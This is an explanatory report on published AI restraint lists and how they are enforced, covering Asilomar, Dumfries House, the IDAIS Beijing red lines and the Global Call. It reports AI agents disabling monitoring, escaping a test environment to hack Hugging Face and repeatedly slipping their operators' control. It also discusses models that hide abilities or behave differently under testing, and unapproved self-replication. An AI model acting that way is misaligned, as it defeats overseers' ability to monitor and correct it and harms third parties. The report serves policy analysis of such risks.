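# Restraint lists and development guidelines for advanced AI: what they contain and how they are enforced

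## What these lists are and what enforcement can mean

A restraint list is a published set of things that artificial intelligence (AI) systems, their developers or their users must not do, or may do only on stated conditions. Researchers, convening institutions, governments and AI companies have all written them. They range from statements of principle that anyone may sign to statutes that impose fines. Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks fall between the two. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. In a safety framework, a company sets out which model abilities call for which safeguards, and how those abilities and safeguards affect training and release.

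Writers often call an entry on these lists a red line, meaning a limit that should hold without exception. The term covers quite different things, and whether anyone could tell that a line had been crossed depends on which one is meant.

### Four kinds of entry

A ban on a use of AI restricts the people who use the software rather than the software. European Union law, for example, forbids companies and public offices from social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct or character and treating them worse because of the score. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists social scoring among the law's "red lines".

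A ban on a behaviour restricts the AI system itself, whatever its user wanted. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article of March 2025 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council, distinguishes unacceptable behaviours from unacceptable uses. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) might find that the easiest way to help its user is to watch a third person through a webcam. The surveillance would be unacceptable even if the user's request was legitimate. Russell and his colleagues also give self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples. They expect penalties after the fact to deal with unacceptable uses, as with most human conduct, but say unacceptable behaviours may also need design requirements that engineers meet in advance.

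A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which specified safeguards become mandatory, though the ability itself need not be forbidden. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described it in March of that year, OpenAI's framework graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model's overall grade was its highest grade in any category. OpenAI has since revised the framework, but this version shows the general design. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), crossing such a threshold can require a company to pause deployment or tighten its information security.

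A process duty requires someone to test, report or publish. For example, California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

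The same hazard can appear in all four forms, so a reader who knows only that a list covers biological weapons doesn't know what kind of rule it contains. A state can punish people who use a chatbot to make a biological weapon (a banned use). The World Economic Forum article has an entry against AI systems advising on weapons of mass destruction (a banned behaviour). OpenAI graded its models on CBRN ability (a capability threshold). SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess the risk that a model gives expert-level help with such weapons (a process duty).

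### Why the kind of entry matters for checking

Uses of AI happen in the world, where people may notice them and complain, but this also makes them harder to control. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, an authority can test a capability before release, but it can enforce a rule on uses only after misconduct or harm has occurred.

Capabilities and behaviours need different tests. A capability test measures what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it, while a behaviour test is meant to predict what the model will do when left to its task, in circumstances the tester may not have thought of. A good result on a behaviour test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that misbehaves may also hide it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts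 and disable monitoring. California's attorney general cites this disclosure in the lawsuit against the company described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Process duties are the easiest to check because they leave documents. A checker can confirm that a report exists by its due date, but cannot tell from the report alone whether it is true or whether the testing behind it was any good.

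The wording of an entry also causes problems. Russell and his colleagues want red lines to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but they concede that several of their own examples fall short. What counts as advice on a weapon depends on what the user already knows and intends, and what counts as defamation varies from country to country. Making an entry more precise can create another problem. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it matches the abstract danger that prompted it. Nobody knows how to measure the dangerous thing, "autonomous self-improvement", and a measurable substitute such as a programming test score may have little to do with the danger. Another participant worried that lines drawn too early would hold back useful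 work. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Companies' thresholds remain mostly vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds them largely qualitative, so how they apply depends a good deal on who interprets them.

### Which models the rules cover

Many of the newer lists apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. That definition is too imprecise for a law, so legislators have settled on the amount of computation used in training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

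The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society that the most capable of these models could cause. It presumes that a model is in this most capable class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so a model can be subject to the heavier European duties without being covered by SB 53.

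Computation is a rough measure of a model's ability, and a recital of the EU AI Act calls it only "one of the relevant approximations". It is practical because a developer can estimate the computation for a training run before the run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to reconsider the definition every year and to weigh, among other things, whether people outside the company could verify that a model meets it.

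### The means of enforcement

Seven means of enforcement recur across the lists. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest, ranked by what the enforcer can compel.

| Means | Who acts | What they must be able to observe | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Journalists, researchers, customers, staff | Public conduct, to set beside public promises | Criticism, perhaps lost business or lost employees |
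| Public reporting | The developer publishes and outsiders compare | Dated documents with enough detail to contradict | A contradiction on the record, which others may use |
| Outside evaluation | An external evaluator | The model, or the developer's internal controls | An adverse finding, with no penalty of its own |
| Contract | The other party, such as a buyer or a public authority | Whatever the terms open to inspection | Whatever the terms provide, such as termination or damages |
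| General consumer and nuisance law | Usually an attorney general | Evidence of deception or of danger to the public | Civil penalties, surrendered profits, court orders |
| Dedicated regulator with fines | A public body with powers over AI | Documents and model access, on demand | Fines, often a share of turnover |
| Approval before release | A licensing or certifying authority | The developer's evidence of safety, in advance | No lawful release |

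Reputation works as enforcement only if outsiders can see a company's conduct, and the company usually controls what they see. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI laboratories design their own voluntary commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria for judging them and revise the text on their own, under pressure from competitors who may already have loosened theirs. Outsiders can still assess companies on public evidence, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did for 16 of them. On a pledge to help outsiders find and report flaws, half of the companies scored zero and the average was 34%. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it, and it is hard to tell which from public evidence.

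Mandatory reporting narrows that gap. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These documents are useful partly because an enforcer can later compare what a company promised with what it did.

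An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's controls. Testing a model may need only an account and some time, whereas checking controls requires seeing internal records and talking to staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argued that there was no way to confirm companies' safety claims with confidence, so the public had to take companies at their word or piece together unreliable signals. It proposed audits by qualified, independent third parties. SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved, but on the law's wording it could report that it used none.

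A contract can give an outsider rights that no statute grants. For example, a hospital or bank that buys an AI system can insist on auditing it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models this relationship mathematically. In the model, a buyer who cannot easily switch vendors monitors less, and a vendor who controls the evidence can satisfy the purchasing rules without reducing much harm. Independent audit rights and the ability to move to a competitor both help, but the model is theoretical and has not been tested against data on real purchases. Public authorities can also use contracts. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California officials when it restructured in 2025, according to Politico reporting relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The terms reportedly include an internal committee that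 reviews the safety and security of each model.

States can sue AI companies under general laws that contain no AI-specific list. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, along with court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits. No court has yet ruled. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, covered in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), seeks up to $10,000 per violation. At these rates, the total penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations, and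 the court orders may matter more.

The bigger advantage of a lawsuit may be the evidence it brings out. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had made public. Journalists and independent researchers had been working from the smaller number. The 80 cases are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

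A dedicated regulator can demand information before a scandal occurs. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to its *Article 101* page, withholding documents and refusing access to the model for an evaluation are themselves grounds for a fine. For practices banned by the EU AI Act, the ceiling rises to €35 million or 7% of turnover. SB 53 falls between this rung and the one below it because it was written for AI, but only the state's attorney general, whose remit is general, can enforce it. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a single violation costs less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad press would cost some companies more, so the table is not a ranking of deterrence.

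Approval before release requires the developer to show that a system is safe before putting it on the market, whereas everywhere else on the scale someone has to show that the developer did wrong. The World Economic Forum article mentions licensing and certification, and suggests that a certificate might require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Its models are aviation and nuclear energy. Applying them to AI is difficult because, although engineers can specify what a safe aircraft must withstand, nobody has yet written an equivalent test for several of the red lines above.

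### Four questions to ask of any list

What does the list forbid? Who decides that someone has crossed a line? How would they know? And what follows?

The July hack is a useful test case because the World Economic Forum's list of possible red lines had included "no breaking into computer systems" sixteen months earlier. The prohibition is clear enough, and OpenAI's agents did what it describes. But the article doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a breach has occurred, and Russell and his colleagues say that listing a red line does not mean they advocate putting it into regulation. The incident became known because OpenAI announced it on 21 July, and the state also got the larger count of failures from the company. The list had no means of enforcement, and the breach had no consequences under it. Any legal consequences come from a business statute and the law of nuisance, neither of which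 mentions AI agents.

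## Principles from research and convening bodies: Asilomar and Dumfries House

Most statements of AI principles are enforced only by reputation. Anyone can write one, and nobody is responsible for checking whether its endorsers follow it. Two prominent examples came out of private gatherings. AI researchers agreed on the Asilomar AI Principles in January 2017 at a conference centre on the California coast, and King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026.

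### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the 2017 Asilomar conference. It first collected recommendations from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a draft list, then surveyed invitees for changes and additions. At the conference, small groups rewrote the items, and a final survey asked attendees how far they supported each version. The final list kept only the 23 items that at least 90% of attendees agreed with.

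Requiring 90% agreement favours wording that few people can object to, and the Asilomar principles are mostly worded this way. In the text, which LegiScan reproduces as part of a California resolution, only three of the 23 principles use "must". Nearly all the others use "should". The only "must not" bars AI applied to personal data from "unreasonably" curtailing people's liberty. The institute conceded that the list was incomplete and open to differing interpretations.

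Under the first five principles, headed "Research Issues", researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence, fund research on making AI beneficial, talk to policymakers, build trust among themselves and avoid racing. The next thirteen, "Ethics and Values", cover safety, finding out why a system caused harm, explanations for automated decisions in court, the responsibility of designers, human values (two principles), privacy and liberty (two), sharing the benefits (two), human control over what to delegate, respect for civic processes, and autonomous weapons. The last five, "Longer-Term Issues", deal with systems far more capable than those of 2017, including superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people at almost everything).

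Thousands of people later signed the list, including Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers.

### The items that restrain development

Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", is narrower than its title suggests. The principle is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This lets a company go as fast as it likes as long as it doesn't skimp on safety, and the field had no agreed safety standards in 2017.

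In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI responded to a similar worry with a more specific promise. It would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Outsiders can at least argue about whether a rival has reached that point, although OpenAI would still decide.

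Under principle 19, the capability caution, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on AI capabilities, since researchers disagree about how capable AI could become. This matters for planning, because a company that assumes its models will never be able to help design a pathogen has no reason to test for that ability. The principle does not limit what developers may build.

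Principle 22 comes closest to a rule about a particular technology. It allows developers to build AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, but only under "strict safety and control measures". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself, or builds a better successor, which then does the same again. Because the principle covers only systems "designed" to do these things, it leaves out a system that starts copying itself without anyone having designed it to, which is arguably the more worrying case. It is also unclear whether the principle covers a company whose current model writes much of the code for the next one while its engineers stay in charge. The World Economic Forum list by Russell and his colleagues is stricter, since it rules out self-replication entirely.

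Principle 18 reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It is not addressed to anyone. A race also takes at least two parties, and each can claim that it is only keeping up with the other. A country that builds such weapons without a rival hasn't obviously breached the principle.

### What California did with the principles

In 2018 California's legislature passed Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which expressed support for the 23 Asilomar principles as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. The text on LegiScan comes from a later resolution, ACR 96, which again quotes all 23.

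The 2018 concurrent resolution recorded the opinion of the two houses but had no legal force. It imposed no duties on developers and gave officials no inspection powers. Under California's constitution, the legislature can make law only by statute, and can enact a statute only by passing a bill.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate that serves as the base of his charity, the King's Foundation. The question was whether they could stand behind a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions between leaders, then ran confidential talks on the text and published it in December. ABP Live's *Britain’s King Charles celebrates new set of ‘Humane Principles for AI’* covers all ten principles, which in substance are:

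1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve human beings and the environment.
4. Power must carry responsibility and should not be unaccountable.
5. Human accountability must be maintained where the stakes are ultimate.
6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
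8. The benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly.
9. AI should expand opportunities for fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity.
10. AI should improve access to education, particularly for the young and disadvantaged.

Some of the text under the headings is more specific than the headings themselves. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-page document that requires humans to make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom. The sixth principle also covers robots and self-driving cars. The "burdens" in the eighth include the energy, water and land that AI uses, and the ninth includes protecting the entry-level jobs in which young people start.

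News reports differ on what the fifth principle requires. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, humans must always be in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate". According to ABP Live, the principle requires human accountability *where* the stakes are ultimate. Control means that someone can stop the system, whereas accountability may mean only that someone answers for it afterwards, and "where" limits the duty to the gravest cases. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), which draws on the text the BBC circulated, supports the narrower reading.

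The passage closest to a red line, which Infobae cites from the Guardian, states that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement, and that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards will be held accountable. This goes further than Asilomar, which allowed self-replicating systems under strict controls. But the limits would not apply until governments agree on them, which the UK's prime minister hopes to secure through the G20 group of large economies. The passage does not commit any company to observing the limits before then.

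### Taking part and signing

Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, but press accounts describe their role differently. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that the technology firms "agreed" the principles. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the guidelines as "developed with" the firms, and Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, describes them as "drawn up with" the firms. The document itself has no list of signatories and creates no enforcement mechanism, according to Faisal.

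Neither Asilomar nor Dumfries House produced a written commitment from a company that an outsider could cite. The people who signed the Asilomar principles did not sign on behalf of companies, and the Dumfries House meeting produced no signatures, although companies attended.

At the launch, executives made statements stronger than most of the ten principles. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for working with countries, said it was up to AI developers to see that "safety sets the pace of progress" and that people never lose control. He spoke less than three weeks after California sued OpenAI over agents that had escaped the company's control. Hassabis told guests that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right". A journalist could quote these remarks back to the executives, but the remarks aren't part of the text.

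In its launch statement, carried by IT-Online (2026), Ditchley says, "The aim of the Principles is not to prescribe a regulatory system." The principles are meant to set out values and limits that people can use to judge their choices. Hassabis praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by. Russell also welcomed the principles, but he saw the absence of rules as a reason for governments to step in, telling the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies can't go on deciding alone what happens.

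The king said he had heard there was robust debate and at times disagreement. Because the drafting was confidential, nobody outside the talks can tell what the disagreements were about, or whether a company had a firmer limit removed. The Asilomar organisers at least published the rule they used to decide which items to keep.

### Which items could anyone show to be broken?

To show a breach, someone needs a specific act, a person or company the rule applies to, and access to the evidence. Most of the 33 items don't describe an act. Examples include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and the Asilomar principle that advanced AI should be managed with "commensurate care and resources". The table below lists the items that come closest to meeting these conditions, along with two that look like restraints but are hard to break.

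| Item | What would show a breach | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar 8: explanations in court | A court relies on an autonomous system whose reasoning no competent person can audit | "Satisfactory" is open to argument |
| Asilomar 12: access to one's own data | A person asks for their data and the holder refuses | Little, though the item doesn't name who must comply |
| Asilomar 5: no corner-cutting | Internal records of a skipped safety test | No standard to compare against, and the company holds the records |
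| Asilomar 22: self-improving systems | Such a system running without strict controls | "Strict" has no measure, and the system is inside the company |
| Asilomar 18: arms race | No single act would | A race involves several states, each blaming the others |
| Dumfries House: human decisions on killing, conviction, care and freedom | A system makes such a decision alone | A person may approve the decision without considering it |
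| Dumfries House: no dangerous capabilities without safeguards | A developer builds one with no safeguards at all | Any safeguard, however weak, might count |
| Dumfries House 7: honest by design | A system deceives its users | The duty concerns design, so one lie may not be a breach |

The Dumfries House rule on human decisions is the best of these. It names four kinds of decision, and in three of them an affected person can complain. It is also stricter than Asilomar's principle 16, which lets humans choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions and so allows them to delegate any decision, including one to kill.

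A rule that decisions must "stay with a human" can still be met with almost no human review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months using a system that flagged claims for rejection, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If ProPublica was right, a human formally made every one of those decisions, and the rule would have been satisfied. A workable rule would also need to specify how much time the person must have and what they must see, and require that they can realistically say no.

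Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers now have to put them into practice. That means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being equipped to intervene when something goes wrong. An auditor could check for these process duties, but the ten principles don't spell them out.

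### Whether principles change conduct

Researchers know far more about the contents of such lists than about their effects. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, coded the contents of 84 documents. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The documents also differed on what the shared principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

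This comparison covers only texts, so it can't show whether anyone behaved differently, but it suggests a reason why they might not. If "transparency" has several meanings, a company can endorse the word and adopt the meaning it already satisfies. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise on 200 documents and identified 17 recurring principles, so the field doesn't seem to be converging on a short list of rules.

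McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested behaviour more directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is a large professional society whose code covers matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas at work. They told one group to consider the ACM code when deciding what to do, and observed no effect on its answers compared with those of a control group.

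This is discouraging because the participants had the code in mind when they chose, whereas an engineer at an AI company may never have opened the Dumfries House document. But the choices were hypothetical, and 168 people may be too few to reveal a small effect. The experiment also tested only one way a code might work, by changing an individual's judgement. An engineer who already thinks a release is unsafe might cite a published principle when arguing with a manager, and vignettes answered alone can't test that.

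Later research inside companies gives some reason to doubt that route as well. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in organisations that prioritised product launches. Ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. The companies had ethics policies, but their practices didn't match them. This evidence is qualitative and doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does trace the problem to deadlines and incentives, which better-written principles wouldn't change.

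In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter quoted the Asilomar principle on commensurate care and resources, stated that this level of planning and management was not happening, and described AI laboratories as locked in an out-of-control race. The race might have been worse without the principles, though this can't be tested. Still, it is hard to read the letter as anything other than an admission that the principle on race avoidance had not worked.

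### Whether later law adopts their terms

Defenders of such lists can reasonably reply that principles were meant to settle a vocabulary that legislators later make binding, and were never supposed to restrain anyone by themselves.

Some principles in the EU AI Act can be traced to earlier voluntary guidelines. In 2019 a group of experts published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI with seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. A recital in the Act cites the guidelines and lists all seven. Several are also the subject of binding articles on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Environmental well-being ended up mainly in voluntary codes of conduct.

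So the reply holds, at least for this list. But the European Commission had appointed the experts and was already considering legislation when they wrote for it, whereas Asilomar and Dumfries House had no such sponsor.

Brazil shows a similar progression. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* lists the principles in Brazil's national AI strategy, which match the OECD's, and then those in the Brazilian bill of May 2023. Both include transparency, robustness and accountability. The bill adds "auditability" and "full reparation for damage", which would let an injured person act on the principles.

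California is the obvious place to look for Asilomar's influence on legislation, because its legislature endorsed the list in 2018 and passed SB 53 in 2025. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks", and SB 53 makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. But the law's findings credit a working group on frontier models, and SB 53, unlike principle 21, defines catastrophic risk, by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. At least one principle came after the law it resembles. The right to access one's own data, principle 12, was already in the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2016, nine months before the conference.

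## Red lines proposed by scientists

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on a shorter and more specific list than Asilomar's. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang had started the previous October. A larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, followed in September 2025 and asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

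### The Beijing statement

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, which the signatories describe as a partial list:

1. Replication or improvement: an AI system should not be "able to" copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
2. Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
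3. Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

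The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, which is much stricter than forbidding the act. A model that could copy itself would be in breach even if it never had. Customers also pay for the skills involved, such as programming and running servers, and a developer can't easily remove the dangerous use and keep the rest. The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because a tester can't trust a good result from a model that can hide its abilities.

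*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists 25 signatories, including Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Two worked at large Chinese developers, Zhang Peng as chief executive of Zhipu AI and Li Hang as head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed.

On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That enthusiasm was not a commitment, but some of the signatories have since gained official roles. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025.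 MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI.

The statement also has a plan for enforcement, which the Asilomar principles lacked. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a set level of computation or ability, and national regulators would adopt common requirements. International auditors would check whether each country's rules met the standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to use testing, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. The main penalty is therefore loss of market access, which works only if the countries with the largest markets take part. The two largest, the United States and China, are also home to most of the leading developers.

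At a later meeting in Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that developers demonstrate to their own governments that they will not cross the Beijing lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an international body would coordinate and could later set verification standards. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls.

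By 2026 the scientists were more worried about the near term. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their forecast that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. The London declaration puts more emphasis on preparing for attacks, for example by protecting critical infrastructure.

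### The Global Call

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profit organisations, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched around the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its central demand is that governments reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, and that these lines be operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms".

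*Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reported more than 200 signatories at the launch. The campaign now claims over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, signed as individuals. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) signed as a company, but no large American developer did.

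The call itself contains no list of red lines. The organisers give examples in a separate set of answers to common questions, where they add that the campaign does not endorse any specific line and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. Six of their ten examples restrict uses of AI:

- letting AI make nuclear launch decisions
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
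- social scoring and mass surveillance
- passing an AI system off as a human
- generating child sexual abuse material, or manipulating children
- persuading whole populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

The other four, which the organisers class as behaviours, cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them. Most are written as bans on building or releasing a system with a certain ability, so a company would be the one to break them.

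Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, since a person who objects to one example can still support the general idea. But it also means the 300 signatures show little about support for any particular prohibition. The Beijing statement has far fewer signatories, but each of them endorsed five specific prohibitions.

Even if everything had gone to plan, an enforceable treaty would not have existed by the campaign's deadline, the end of 2026. By then, the organisers planned to have either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments starting them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, one of their precedents, opened for signature in 1968 after years of talks and took effect in 1970.

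### What a treaty would contain

The organisers want any treaty to have three parts: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee the treaty. They would model this body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would write common audit methods and check whether systems comply. National governments would handle enforcement by licensing advanced AI systems, requiring safety audits and imposing penalties under their own laws.

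Verification is the hardest of these to design. IAEA inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, whereas an AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible methods. One proposal was to require companies that rent out computing power to log very large jobs, so that regulators can see where someone is training a powerful model. This depends on dangerous models needing a lot of computation, and participants pointed out that more efficient methods could produce the same abilities with much less.

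Another proposal was a cryptographic commitment. Before release, a developer would publish a short code calculated from its records of a model's training and abilities. The code would reveal nothing about the records' contents, but it would no longer match if the developer later altered them, so outsiders could prove tampering. Someone would still have to test the model to check that the original records were accurate.

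Participants discussed licensing private verification organisations. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, the organisations would work out technical criteria and test models against them, and a developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. Companies such as UL Solutions already certify electrical goods in a similar way. Unlike electrical goods, though, some AI models behave differently when they are being tested.

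### Turning one line into a test

Self-replication is a good example of how to define a red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes it as easier to define than power seeking because it involves identifiable actions. The post's method is to describe one case that is clearly acceptable and one that is clearly not, then use further cases to narrow the grey area between them. The thresholds and rules in the rest of this example are illustrative, and no government has adopted them.

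Start with the definition. It is clearly acceptable for an AI agent to start a second copy of itself on its operator's own servers, through a feature the operator switched on for that purpose. It is clearly unacceptable for the agent to put a working copy of its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) on an outside computer without anyone's knowledge. Harder cases lie between these:

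- An engineer tells an agent to keep a website running, and the agent adds copies of itself when traffic rises. Did the engineer approve the copies?
- An agent leaves a small program on another machine that keeps calling the original model. No weights have moved, but the agent's activity now continues somewhere its operator isn't watching.
- A person approves a copy because the agent misdescribed what it was for.

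A workable definition could require a named person to approve in advance each place where copies may run. It could also treat approval obtained by deception as invalid and count programs that keep the agent active elsewhere as copies.

The tasks can test ability or behaviour. In an ability test, evaluators tell the model to copy itself inside a sealed simulation with fake accounts and servers, and see whether it can. In a behaviour test, they give the model ordinary work in which an unapproved copy would be convenient, and record whether it makes one. The Beijing wording, "able to", calls for an ability test, but a regulator who cares mainly about what happens in deployment would want both.

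Someone then has to set the pass mark, and a rate that looks low can still mean many violations. If a model makes no unapproved copy in 300 runs of the behaviour test, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of runs, or 1%. If customers then run the model a million times a day in similar situations, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 unapproved copies daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and even that assumes the test resembles real work and the model can't distinguish the two.

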